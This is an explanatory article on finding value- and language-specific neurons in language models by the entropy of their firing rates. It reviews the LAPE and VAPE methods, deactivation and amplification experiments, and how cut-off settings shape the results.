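# Finding value-specific neurons in language models by the entropy of their firing rates

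## What does it mean for a neuron to belong to a value?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its behaviour, and nobody decides what each one should do. Interpretability research tries to work out which parts of a trained model do what. One branch looks for value-specific neurons, which are single units that a researcher assigns to a human value such as justice, patriotism or freedom.

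The method gives the model many texts, each labeled with the value it concerns, and counts how often each neuron switches on under each label. It then computes the entropy of each neuron's firing rates, which measures how evenly they are spread across the labels. Entropy is high for neurons that switch on about equally often under all labels and low for those that switch on mostly under one or a few. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo et al., 2024) introduced this score to find neurons for particular languages and named it language activation probability entropy (LAPE). *Following the Whispers of Values* (Hu, Xu et al., 2025) computed the same score across twelve Chinese social values and named it value activation probability entropy (VAPE).

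### Neurons, gates and firing

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To compute these probabilities, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token in the sequence, called a hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token's hidden state separately. Both add their results to the hidden state, which then goes to the next layer.

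In its plain form the feed-forward block computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(h) = \sigma(hW_1)\,W_2$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices of weights, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. Take column $j$ of $W_1$. The block multiplies its entries by those of $h$, adds up the products and applies $\sigma$ to the sum. That column followed by the activation function is a neuron, and the number that comes out is its activation on that token. Row $j$ of $W_2$ holds what the neuron contributes: the block adds this row to the hidden state in proportion to the activation. So the column settles when a neuron switches on, and the row settles what difference that makes to the rest of the computation. The entropy method records only the switching on.

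Tang and colleagues count about 352,000 of these units in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, and 2.29 million in the 70-billion version.

Without the activation function, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix. The simplest such function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a neuron is either off or on. Newer functions are smoother. SiLU multiplies the sum $z$ by $\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$, a number between 0 and 1, which gives 1.76 for $z = 2$ and −0.24 for $z = -2$. The output has the same sign as the sum, so a neuron with a negative sum outputs a negative number instead of zero.

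Many current models also use a gated block. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) set out a family of these, and the SwiGLU version, with SiLU as its activation function, went into the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen models, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts. Its formula has a third matrix:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(h) = \big(\sigma(hW_1)\otimes hW_3\big)\,W_2$$

The sign $\otimes$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. For each token, a neuron now has a gate activation, computed with $W_1$ and $\sigma$, and a second signal, computed with $W_3$, which passes through no activation function and can be positive or negative. Their product determines how much of the neuron's row in $W_2$ enters the hidden state. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) calls $W_1$ the gate projection, $W_3$ the up projection and $W_2$ the down projection,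 names also used in model code.

Tang and colleagues count a neuron as active, or firing, on a token when its gate activation exceeds zero, regardless of the second signal. Hu and colleagues apply the same rule, though they write out only the plain block. A neuron with a gate activation of 1.76 and a second signal of −3 fires, and the block adds the neuron's row multiplied by −5.28. If the second signal is close to zero, the neuron still fires but contributes almost nothing. Deactivating a neuron means holding its activation at zero while the model runs. In a gated block, this makes the product of the two signals zero.

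### Two lists of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the best-known theory of what people value. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) describes values as beliefs, tied to emotion, about desirable goals. People use them as standards for judging actions and rank them by importance. Unlike norms and attitudes, values apply across situations. A value dimension is one category in a list of such values, and research on value neurons has used two lists.

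| List | Group | Value dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese social values | National | Prosperity, Democracy, Civility, Harmony |
| | Social | Freedom, Equality, Justice, Rule of Law |
| | Individual | Patriotism, Dedication, Integrity, Friendliness |
| Schwartz's basic values | Openness to change | Self-direction, Stimulation, Hedonism (in part) |
| | Conservation | Security, Conformity, Tradition |
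| | Self-enhancement | Power, Achievement, Hedonism (in part) |
| | Self-transcendence | Universalism, Benevolence |

The Chinese list is a political programme that the Communist Party put forward at its 18th Congress in 2012. It contains twelve values, each written with two characters. A party document available in English as DigiChina's *Opinions Concerning Fostering and Practicing the Socialist Core Value View* (2013) groups them into objectives for the nation, orientations for society and standards for individual citizens. Hu and colleagues instead put Justice and Rule of Law at the national level and Civility and Harmony at the societal level. This does not affect the score, which treats the twelve values as separate labels regardless of level.

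Schwartz distinguishes his ten values by the goal behind each. He thinks they are probably universal because they meet needs that all people share as organisms, as partners in cooperation and as members of groups. He arranges the values in a circle, where an act that serves one value tends to fit with its neighbours and conflict with the values across from it. Openness to change is therefore opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. The Chinese list does not mark any values as opposites.

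Both lists have overlapping categories. Hedonism belongs to two of Schwartz's groups. Hu and colleagues define Justice partly as equal opportunity and legal fairness, and Equality partly as equal opportunities and legal equality. If a neuron fires on texts about both Justice and Equality, the cause may be these definitions rather than a fault in the method.

### What value-labelled text looks like

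Hu and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write their texts. Each is a short first-person story with two options, one that upholds the value and one that violates it, and a rationale for upholding it. An invented example for Integrity:

> I work the till at my uncle's bakery. This morning a customer paid with a fifty and I gave her change for a hundred. She left before either of us noticed. An hour later she came back for her umbrella and asked whether the change had been right. My uncle will take any shortfall out of my wages.
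>
> Option A: I tell her about the mistake, ask for the fifty back, and tell my uncle too.
>
> Option B: I say it was fine, and later blame the shortfall on the other cashier.
>
> Rationale: Option A is right, because integrity means owning up to a mistake even when lying would save money.

Every token here counts as an Integrity token, "umbrella" and "the" as much as "integrity", and so do the tokens of the dishonest option. The firing rate of a neuron for a value $v$ is the share of all tokens under that label on which the neuron fires:

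$$p_v = \frac{1}{T_v}\sum_{t=1}^{T_v} \mathbb{I}(a_t > 0)$$

$T_v$ is the number of tokens in the texts for $v$, $a_t$ is the neuron's activation on token $t$ (the gate activation, in a gated block), and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the texts for Integrity contain a million tokens and a neuron fires on 80,000 of them, its rate is 8%. The papers call this rate activation probability or activation frequency. With twelve values, each neuron has twelve rates, which the entropy score reduces to one number.

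A dilemma involves competing concerns, but each of these texts carries a single label. The bakery story is as much about wages and blame as about honesty, so the firing rates it produces may not reflect honesty alone. The texts also include the approved answer and the argument for it, so the rates describe a model that is processing somebody else's verdict and has not yet made a choice of its own.

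### From facts to languages to values

The idea that a few feed-forward neurons might carry a fact goes back to Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They gave BERT, an early language model, sentences with a missing word, such as the name of Ireland's capital. For each neuron, they raised the activation in steps from zero to its actual level and added up the effect on the probability of the right answer. They called neurons with a large total across several wordings of the same fact its knowledge neurons. On average, each fact had about four, out of the 36,864 in the model.

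Tang and colleagues looked for neurons tied to languages rather than facts. They judged that most existing ways of identifying neurons directly, including that of Dai and colleagues, took too much computation, so they counted how often each neuron fired instead. This made it practical to score every neuron in a large model. But unlike Dai and colleagues, they did not select neurons by their effect on the answer. They tested for an effect only afterwards, by deactivating the neurons they had selected.

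Work on values followed in April 2025, when Hu and colleagues described their study as the first to identify value-specific neurons in large language models. A month later, *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Schwartz's four higher-order groups and compared how often neurons were active under descriptions of a value and of its reverse. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that the mechanism a model uses to express a value instilled by training partly overlaps with the one it uses when a prompt asks for that value.

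Value-specific neurons are different from two other kinds of neurons with similar names. The "value neurons" of Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, are entries of the hidden state that predict reward, meaning the model's chance of reaching a correct answer. The "entropy neurons" of Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, are feed-forward neurons in the last layer that regulate how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

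### Responding, responding only, and being needed

Someone who calls a unit a value neuron may be making any of three claims.

In the weakest sense, a neuron belongs to a value if it *responds* to it, meaning that its firing rate is higher on text about the value than on other text. Firing rates can establish this for a given collection of texts, but not that the value itself causes the firing, since texts with the same label also share vocabulary and settings. If Schwartz is right that values apply across situations, a neuron for Integrity should fire on text about integrity in tax returns and exam halls as well as at bakery tills. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* lists some neurons whose descriptions mention common function words, or sentences that begin with "This" or "I".

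A stronger claim is that the neuron *responds only* to that value, which is what "specific" ordinarily suggests. Supporting this claim requires comparing the neuron's responses across every value on the list and deciding how to treat similar values, such as Justice and Equality. Even then, the claim holds only relative to the list. A neuron that fires for Patriotism and for none of the other eleven Chinese values might fire just as readily for sport or military history, which are not on the list.

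For anyone who wants to understand or change a model's conduct, the most important claim is that the neuron *is needed*, meaning that the model's choices depend on it. Researchers have to intervene to test this. Hu and colleagues deactivate the selected neurons and check whether the support rate falls. The support rate is the percentage of support the model states for the value-aligned option in a dilemma.

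None of these claims guarantees the next. Dai and colleagues also selected a comparison set of neurons only for high activation on the test sentences. The average activation of that set was 2.47 on texts that expressed the fact and 2.24 on random texts, so it hardly differed between the two. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 1.47% on average, compared with 29.03% for the knowledge neurons. The entropy score would probably discard many neurons in the comparison set, because it looks for differences between categories and these neurons were active everywhere. The result is therefore not direct evidence against LAPE or VAPE, but it does show that strong activation has little to do with being needed. A neuron that passes the entropy test could still have a row in $W_2$ that changes nothing of interest, or a dozen other neurons could have the same effect.

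A neuron can also be necessary for a category without being exclusive to it. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 grade LLaMA-2 70B's answers in several languages from 1 to 10, before and after deactivating the neurons assigned to a given language. The model's French answers scored 4.19 when it was intact, 2.50 without the French neurons, and 2.57 without the Spanish neurons. Some of the drop without the Spanish neurons may come from neurons that the method assigned to both languages. Either way, a drop on the target category is little evidence of exclusivity until someone has measured the drop on the others.

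Hu and colleagues make three different claims about how neurons relate to values. They describe neurons with low entropy as responding mainly to one value and staying inactive for the rest, but in the next sentence they allow that a neuron may be linked to several values. In the abstract, they refer to the neurons "responsible for encoding these values". They are more careful in the limitations section, where they write that they have only begun to explore whether the neurons have a causal effect on behaviour.

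Researchers also disagree about how to test whether a neuron is needed for a value. Su and colleagues hold that deactivation is meaningless for values, and instead amplify the neurons that favour a value and suppress those that favour its opposite. I think this differs less from deactivation than it sounds, because their suppression rule sets any positive activation to zero, which deactivates a neuron that is firing.

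## How does the entropy score pick out a neuron?

The entropy score reduces a neuron's twelve firing rates to one number, so researchers can rank hundreds of thousands of neurons by how strongly their firing concentrates on a few values.

### From counts to a score

The score is computed from the neuron's firing rates. The rate $p_v$ is the number of times the neuron fires on the texts for value $v$, divided by the number of tokens in those texts. Dividing by tokens makes the rates comparable, since the texts for one value may be longer than those for another. For example, a neuron that fires 72,000 times in 1.2 million Justice tokens and 90,000 times in 1.5 million Harmony tokens has a rate of 6% for both.

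The next step divides each rate by the sum of all twelve:

$$\hat p_v = \frac{p_v}{\sum_{u=1}^{12} p_u}$$

These twelve shares add up to one, so they can be read as probabilities. If the texts for every value were equally long and we picked at random one of the tokens on which the neuron fired, $\hat p_v$ would be the probability that the token came from a text about $v$.

Shannon entropy, a measure from the mathematical theory of communication, expresses how uncertain the outcome of such a draw is. Hu and colleagues apply it to the twelve shares:

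$$\mathrm{VAPE} = -\sum_{v=1}^{12}\hat p_v \ln \hat p_v$$

The original score of Tang and colleagues has the same form, with $l$ languages in place of the twelve values:

$$\mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_{k=1}^{l}\hat p_k \ln \hat p_k$$

The score is in nats if the logarithm is natural. Another base would multiply every score by the same constant and leave the ranking of neurons unchanged. The formula doesn't depend on what the categories are, and *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) used it to look for neurons specific to programming languages.

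If a neuron fires under only one value, that value's share is 1, the other shares are 0 and contribute nothing to the sum, and the entropy is 0. If it fires at the same rate under all twelve values, each share is 1/12 and the entropy reaches its maximum of ln 12, or 2.485 nats. For seven languages, the maximum is ln 7, or 1.946 nats. A score of 1.9 is close to the maximum for languages but well below it for values, so scores from lists of different lengths are not directly comparable.

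The entropy is easier to interpret if we take its exponential. This gives the effective number of categories, which is the number of equally active categories that would produce the same entropy. For the Chinese values, it ranges from 1 to 12. A neuron that fires equally often under two values and never under the other ten has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693, and an effective number of 2.

The entropy score does not show which values a neuron fires for most often, because it would stay the same if the neuron's rates for Justice and Patriotism were swapped. Researchers therefore look at the firing rates again to assign each selected neuron to one or more categories.

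### Three example neurons

Three invented neurons show what the score is sensitive to.

| Neuron | Rate on Justice | Rate on each other value | Share for Justice | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 52.2% | 1.839 | 6.3 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 8.3% | 2.485 | 12 |
| C | 0.6% | 0.05% | 52.2% | 1.839 | 6.3 |

The rates of neuron A add up to 0.60 + 11 × 0.05 = 1.15. Justice gets a share of 0.60/1.15 = 0.5217 and each other value gets 0.05/1.15 = 0.0435, so the entropy is

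$$-0.5217\ln 0.5217 \;-\; 11\times 0.0435\ln 0.0435 \;=\; 0.339 + 1.500 \;=\; 1.839$$

Neuron A's entropy corresponds to an even spread over about six values, even though it fires twelve times as often on Justice as on any other value and most people would call it a Justice neuron. Most of the entropy comes from the background firing, because eleven rates of 5% add up to 55%, almost as much as the 60% for Justice. If the neuron fired on 1% of the other tokens instead of 5%, Justice's share of the summed rates would rise to 85%, and the effective number of values would fall to 2.2.

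The length of the list matters for the same reason. If there were six other values instead of eleven, Justice would have a share of two thirds at the same firing rates. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) count this dependence on the chosen set of languages as a limitation of LAPE. With only one category, every neuron that fires at all has an entropy of zero.

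Neuron B fires on Justice texts exactly as often as A does, so a method that picked neurons by their firing rate on Justice alone could not distinguish them. The entropy score separates them because it also uses their firing rates on the other values, and B gets the highest possible entropy.

Neuron C's firing rates are A's divided by 100. Their sum is also a hundredth of A's, so dividing each rate by the sum gives C the same shares and the same entropy as A. Normalising therefore discards all information about how active a neuron is. C fires on six in a thousand Justice tokens and one in two thousand other tokens, but the score ranks it level with A.

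When a neuron fires even more rarely, chance alone can give it a low score. If a neuron fires on only three tokens in the collection, those tokens can cover at most three values, so its entropy cannot exceed ln 3, or 1.099, and it would rank ahead of neuron A. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) gives this kind of trivially low entropy as the reason for requiring a minimum firing rate. Tang and colleagues also require a minimum, which neuron C would fail to meet. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes another remedy, by Zhang and colleagues, which changes the score by subtracting a multiple of the neuron's highest firing rate from its entropy. With a multiple of one, A would score 1.239 and C 1.833, so A would rank first.

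Low firing rates are probably a bigger problem for values than for languages. Every token in a French text is French, but most words in a story about justice could appear in any story. A neuron that fired only on the few words related to justice would not fire on most Justice tokens, so its rates would look more like C's than A's.

### The test on seven languages

Tang and colleagues tested whether low entropy picks out neurons that matter. Their main models were LLaMA-2 in three sizes and BLOOM, an open model with a more even mix of training languages. They mostly used pretrained models without chat training, to limit other influences. They fed the models 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages: English, Simplified Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. They left out Japanese for BLOOM, which had not trained on it. They then selected the 1%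 of neurons with the lowest entropy, assigned them to languages, and deactivated one language's neurons at a time.

They measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the actual next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. They tested on a million tokens per language of Wikipedia text from after September 2022, which was not in the training data of LLaMA-2 or BLOOM.

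In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, deactivating the neurons of one language raised perplexity mainly on that language and had little effect on the others. The same pattern appeared in BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2. Most exceptions involved languages with something in common. Deactivating Chinese neurons harmed performance in Japanese, and vice versa. About 25% of the neurons assigned to the two languages were the same, which Tang and colleagues attributed to shared written characters. They also increased the share of neurons they selected from 0 to 10% and deactivated the French ones. Perplexity rose on French, and Spanish was the only other language on which it rose much.

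The researchers compared LAPE with four alternatives. The first used the firing rate alone and assigned a neuron to any language on which it fired more than 95% of the time. This gave no clear pattern by language, which is unsurprising because a more active version of neuron B would qualify for all seven. The second kept the entropy formula but replaced the firing rates with average activations. With this method, deactivating one language's neurons could harm another language, as when deactivating Indonesian neurons harmed Spanish. The third used weights instead of firing. The researchers trained separate copies of the model on 52,000 instructions per language and looked for weights that changed little in one or two languages and a lot in the others. This also gave no clear pattern. The fourth chose neurons at random, as a baseline.

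LAPE did best of the methods compared, but the comparison left out methods that select neurons by their effect on the output, such as that of Dai and colleagues. The result is good evidence that entropy beats other statistics that take little compute for finding language-specific neurons, but it provides no evidence that entropy beats testing each neuron directly.

Tang and colleagues asked LLaMA-2 70B the same general questions in French and five other languages, leaving out mathematics and coding. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10.

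| Language of the answers | Intact model | Random neurons deactivated | Own neurons deactivated | Lowest score with another language's neurons deactivated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.21 (Japanese) |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 2.57 (Spanish) |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.29 (French) |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.01 (French) |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.34 (Spanish) |
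| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.31 (Chinese) |

In every row, removing the language's own neurons did the most damage. When asked in Simplified Chinese to describe the view from Mount Everest, the model without its Chinese neurons answered in a mix of Traditional characters and English phrases.

The separation between languages is less clear in the ratings than in the perplexity results. Averaged over the six languages, deactivating a language's own neurons lowered its rating by 1.39 points, and deactivating another language's neurons lowered it by 0.63. Deactivating random neurons made almost no difference on average. Neurons assigned to more than one language probably do not explain all of the effect across languages, since deactivating French neurons also lowered the Vietnamese score by 0.69.

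### Where the language neurons are, and why English has so few

The selected neurons are concentrated in the bottom and top layers of LLaMA-2 70B. Of its 80 layers, the second contains about 7,000 of them, layers 5 to 47 have around 100 each, and the last four have more than 1,000 each. To explain this, Tang and colleagues gave the model the same texts in several languages and compared its representations layer by layer. The representations of translated texts quickly became more similar in the bottom layers, stayed similar in the middle and diverged again towards the top. They take this to mean that the bottom layers convert each language into a common form and the top layers convert it back into the words of a particular language.

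The evidence for the top cluster is stronger than for the bottom one. In the original count for the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM, the first twenty layers contain hardly any language neurons, although BLOOM also processes text in many languages. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, applied LAPE to 21 languages in newer models. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, they found most of the language neurons in layers 17 to 28 and few in the first half. Results were similar for Mistral-Nemo and Aya-Expanse.

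LLaMA-2 70B has 836 neurons assigned to English and between 4,980 and 6,154 to each of the other languages, even though English made up about 90% of its training data. Tang and colleagues suggest that a dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. They also found that the model's representations of other languages align more closely with English than with any other language they tested as the centre.

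But the score itself could produce a low count for English. If the model relies on the same neurons for English and for everything it relates to English, those neurons fire on all seven languages, and the score ranks them with neuron B even if English depends on them heavily. A retest in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* supports this. In Llama-3.1-8B, overriding the neurons that LAPE assigned to English did not measurably harm the model's English. A method that compares whole distributions of activations found other neurons whose removal raised the model's loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47 nats per token. VAPE could have just as much trouble finding a value that a model draws on in almost every context.

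### Amplifying the neurons changes the output language

Besides deactivating language neurons to see what a model loses, researchers have raised their activations to see what the neurons can produce. Tang and colleagues did this because LLaMA-2 often answers in English when the question is in another language. Setting the neurons of the intended language to their average activation for that language raised the share of answers in the right language from 40% to 99% for Indonesian, from 60% to 97% for Vietnamese and from 73% to 90% for French. GPT-4's ratings of the content changed much less, rising by 0.05 to 0.51 points in five languages and falling by 0.13 in Vietnamese.

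In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) extended this to 18 languages and to models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma2 and SeaLLMs families. They gave a model an unfinished sentence, such as one about the capital of Ireland, and compared the probabilities of the answer in the original language and in the target language. Holding the target language's neurons at a high level recorded in advance shifted the probabilities towards the target language in more than 90% of cases on average. Moving from Indonesian to Malay, a very similar language, was among the harder cases, with success rates between 48% and 86%.

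This measure is generous because it counts any shift in the right direction. A case is a success even if the probability of the target-language answer only rises from one in a million to two in a million while the other answer's stays the same. Gurgurov and colleagues set a stricter test, in which the model had to answer in the target language without being told to. They asked six simple questions in each of 21 languages, deactivated the neurons of the question's language, and added the target language's average activations to that language's neurons. Llama-3.1-8B answered in the target language in 42% of cases when they used the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, and in 55% when they used 5%. Replacing the activations instead of adding to them lowered these rates to 36% and 43%. It was easier to force answers in languages that are common in training data than in rare ones.

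The effect of amplification is clearest in translation. Rahmanisa and colleagues had models translate from English using prompts that either named the target language or left it out. They scored the output by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. When the prompt did not mention French, the 7-billion-parameter SeaLLMs model scored 0.32, and amplifying its French neurons raised this to about 25. When the prompt did mention French, the model already scored 30.47, and amplification lowered the score by 1.36. Amplification could make up for a prompt that didn't name the language, but it did not make the model better at French.

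### The neurons have done little for performance on tasks

If language neurons contained a model's competence in a language, strengthening them might help the model apply what it has learned in English to languages with less training data. Mondal and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo. They trained the models on English examples of two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and finding the answer to a question in a passage, and then tested them in other languages. During the tests, they replaced the activations of the target language's neurons with various levels typical for that language.

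Setting the neurons to their average activation did not help. Llama 3.1's accuracy on the sentence task went from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese, from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi and from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu. On question answering in Chinese, exact matches fell from 56% to 10%. Training only the language neurons did not help either, and gave about the same results as training randomly chosen ones. Mondal and colleagues suspect that the neurons also take part in the task itself, so that overwriting them destroys information the model needs.

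The results of Rahmanisa and colleagues support the same conclusion. They amplified neurons in six models during three tests of knowledge and reasoning. Amplifying the neurons of the test's own language changed average accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points, depending on the model and test. Amplifying the neurons of other languages changed it by between −7.2 and +0.5 points.

Gurgurov and colleagues report more positive results, with modest gains or no change for most pairs of languages and the most consistent benefits within the Romance and Germanic families. They attribute the difference from Mondal and colleagues partly to adding activations instead of replacing them, which preserves more of what the model has computed from the context. This is plausible, because adding also did better in their test of output language. But unlike Mondal and colleagues, they did not train their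 models on the tasks first, so the two studies started from different baselines and comparing them does not isolate the effect of adding.

Deactivation has also had weaker effects on tasks than on perplexity. Mondal and colleagues found that setting the neurons to zero clearly raised perplexity, but they judged that it did not significantly lower task performance. That fits their sentence task, where Llama 3.1 lost at most 1.5 points, but not their question answering task. When they zeroed the neurons that LAPE had selected, the question answering score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, fell from 64.1 to 49.9 in Hindi and from 77.5 to 63.2 in Chinese.

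LAPE fares worse on multiple-choice tests. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) deactivated LAPE neurons in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Without its Chinese neurons, the model's score on a Chinese exam fell from 34.7% to 34.1%, and without its Vietnamese neurons, its score on a Vietnamese reading test rose from 37.2% to 38.3%. Deactivating the same number of random neurons did more harm, with scores of 31.7% and 36.0%. Le and Li conclude that a neuron can fire preferentially on a language without being necessary for it. Both tests offer four options, so guessing would score about 25% and the model's scores had little room to fall. The comparison with random neurons still counts against LAPE here.

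These findings are compatible with the large drops in GPT-4's ratings. An exam requires the model to understand a question and pick an option, while an open question requires it to write several fluent sentences in the right language. Interfering with neurons that mainly govern word choice near the output could therefore ruin open answers but hardly affect exam scores. Many language neurons are in the top layers, which fits this explanation, although none of the studies tested it directly.

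A low-entropy cutoff may also miss neurons that connect languages. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) identifies two types of neuron that help move hidden states between the regions a model uses for different languages. Most neurons of one type are specific to a language, but most of the other type are not. In response to the negative result of Mondal and colleagues, *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) turned to neurons that languages share.

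## How are the cut-offs set, and what do they decide?

Researchers make three decisions to turn the entropy ranking into a list of neurons for each value. The entropy cut sets what share of neurons to keep, starting from the lowest entropy. The activity floor sets the minimum firing rate a neuron must reach in a category. The assignment rule determines which categories each selected neuron belongs to.

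### The original settings

Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. They set the minimum firing rate at the 95th percentile of the pooled rates of all neurons in all seven languages. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 this was 0.515, so a neuron had to fire on more than 51.5% of the tokens in at least one language. They assigned each selected neuron to every language in which its firing rate exceeded this minimum.

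Suppose a neuron fires on 70% of French tokens, 55% of Spanish tokens and almost never in the other five languages. It counts as both a French and a Spanish neuron. If it fired on 50% of Spanish tokens instead, it would count only as a French neuron. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to them if its entropy is low enough.

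These settings selected about 23,000 of the model's 2.29 million neurons. The counts for the seven languages, including the 836 for English, add up to 34,527, so each selected neuron belongs to 1.5 languages on average.

The order of the steps also affects how many neurons are selected. Tang and colleagues mention the floor after the cut, as a refinement. But neurons that hardly ever fire easily get low scores, so taking the bottom 1% first and then removing the inactive ones should leave well under 1%. Their 23,000 neurons are the full 1%, which suggests that they removed the inactive neurons first. The LAPE run in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* probably used the same order, since it selected 4,587 of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, which is 1% rounded down.

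If the floor is applied before the entropy cut, it limits how many neurons the cut can choose from. By definition, 5% of all firing rates are above the floor. The share of neurons that are eligible therefore ranges from 5%, if every neuron that clears the floor does so in all seven languages, to 35%, if each does so in only one. Keeping 1% of all neurons then means keeping between one in five and one in 35 of the eligible ones. The more evenly neurons fire across the categories, the fewer are eligible and the fewer the entropy ranking excludes.

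### The settings for values

Hu and colleagues set the entropy cut at 1.5% for English texts and 2% for Chinese texts. LLaMA-3-8B, one of their four models, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total, the same as Llama-3.1-8B. The cuts therefore select about 6,880 neurons with English texts and 9,175 with Chinese texts. Split evenly among twelve values, that would be about 573 or 765 neurons per value, and more if some neurons belong to several values.

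They do not explain why the two cuts differ, and the difference complicates one of their comparisons. The neurons they selected with Chinese texts had a larger effect on support rates, and the sets for different values overlapped more. They attribute this to stronger signals in the Chinese texts and to features of the Chinese language. But the Chinese selection is a third larger, which could account for part of both results.

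They associate a neuron with every value for which its firing rate passes an activity floor, but they do not say what the floor is or whether they removed inactive neurons before making the cut. Since they follow the method of Tang and colleagues, they probably also used the 95th percentile, but anyone repeating the study has to guess.

If they did, few neurons were eligible, because their stories about different values share most of their words, and a neuron that clears the floor for one value will usually clear it for most of the others. If 5% of neurons were eligible, selecting 1.5% of all neurons would keep 30% of the eligible ones, and selecting 2% would keep 40%. A neuron could then be selected without being in the most selective quarter of the eligible neurons.

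### What other studies chose

Gurgurov and colleagues tried entropy cuts from 1% to 5%. Before the cut, they removed neurons that did not reach the 95th percentile in any language. After the cut, they used the same percentile to assign the remaining neurons to languages, and many were assigned to more than one. With the 1% cut in Llama-3.1-8B, Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's total.

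*Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* applied the floor in the same two places, with a cut of 5% and twelve languages with little training data. It selected neurons for further training, where a list that includes too many neurons does less harm than in a test of specificity. In Llama-3.1-8B, the lists ranged from 1,150 neurons for Georgian to 6,020 for Welsh and totalled 37,547 entries. If the 5% refers to all of the model's neurons, the average selected neuron belongs to about 1.6 languages.

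The same settings could fail completely on more similar categories. If every active neuron fired about equally often in all twelve categories, the floor would leave 5% of neurons and a 5% cut would keep all of them, so the entropy score would not affect the selection.

Two studies replaced the assignment rule so that every category got the same number of neurons. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* first used the original settings, which gave each language a different number of neurons, and then selected about 400 per language instead. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, looked for neurons tied to 25 cultures in models that answer questions about images. They applied the floor, pooled the 5% of neurons with the lowest entropy, and gave each culture the 1% that fired most often on its questions.

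Lists of equal length make categories easier to compare, but they also assign neurons to every category, whether or not the model processes that category separately. In the culture study, each of the 25 lists holds 1% of neurons, and the pool they are drawn from holds 5%. If both percentages refer to all the model's neurons, the average neuron in the pool would appear on five lists.

| Study | Categories | Entropy cut | Activity floor | Assignment |
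|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 7 languages | 1% | 95th percentile (0.515 in LLaMA-2 70B) | Every language above the floor |
| Hu and colleagues | 12 values | 1.5% (English), 2% (Chinese) | No number given | Every value above the threshold |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | 21 languages | 1% to 5% | 95th percentile | Every language above the floor |
| *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement* | 12 languages | 5% | 95th percentile | Every language above the floor |
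| *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared* | 11 programming languages and English | 1% by default | 95th percentile (0.531 in CodeLlama 7B, 0.554 in Llama 3.1 8B) | About 400 neurons for each language |
| Zhao and colleagues | 25 cultures | 5% | 95th percentile | The 1% that fire most often for each culture |

### How much the results depend on the settings

*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* calls LAPE ["highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds"], and its own results show this. When about 400 neurons were selected per language, deactivating one language's neurons raised perplexity mainly on that language. In Llama 3.1 8B, deactivating more neurons usually widened the gap between the target language and the others, but much less so for C# and Java, whose representations in the model resemble those of several other programming languages.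 In CodeLlama 7B, a model with extra training on code, the effects were small at first, and once more than 12,500 neurons were deactivated, about 3.5% of the model's neurons, perplexity sometimes rose more on other languages than on the target.

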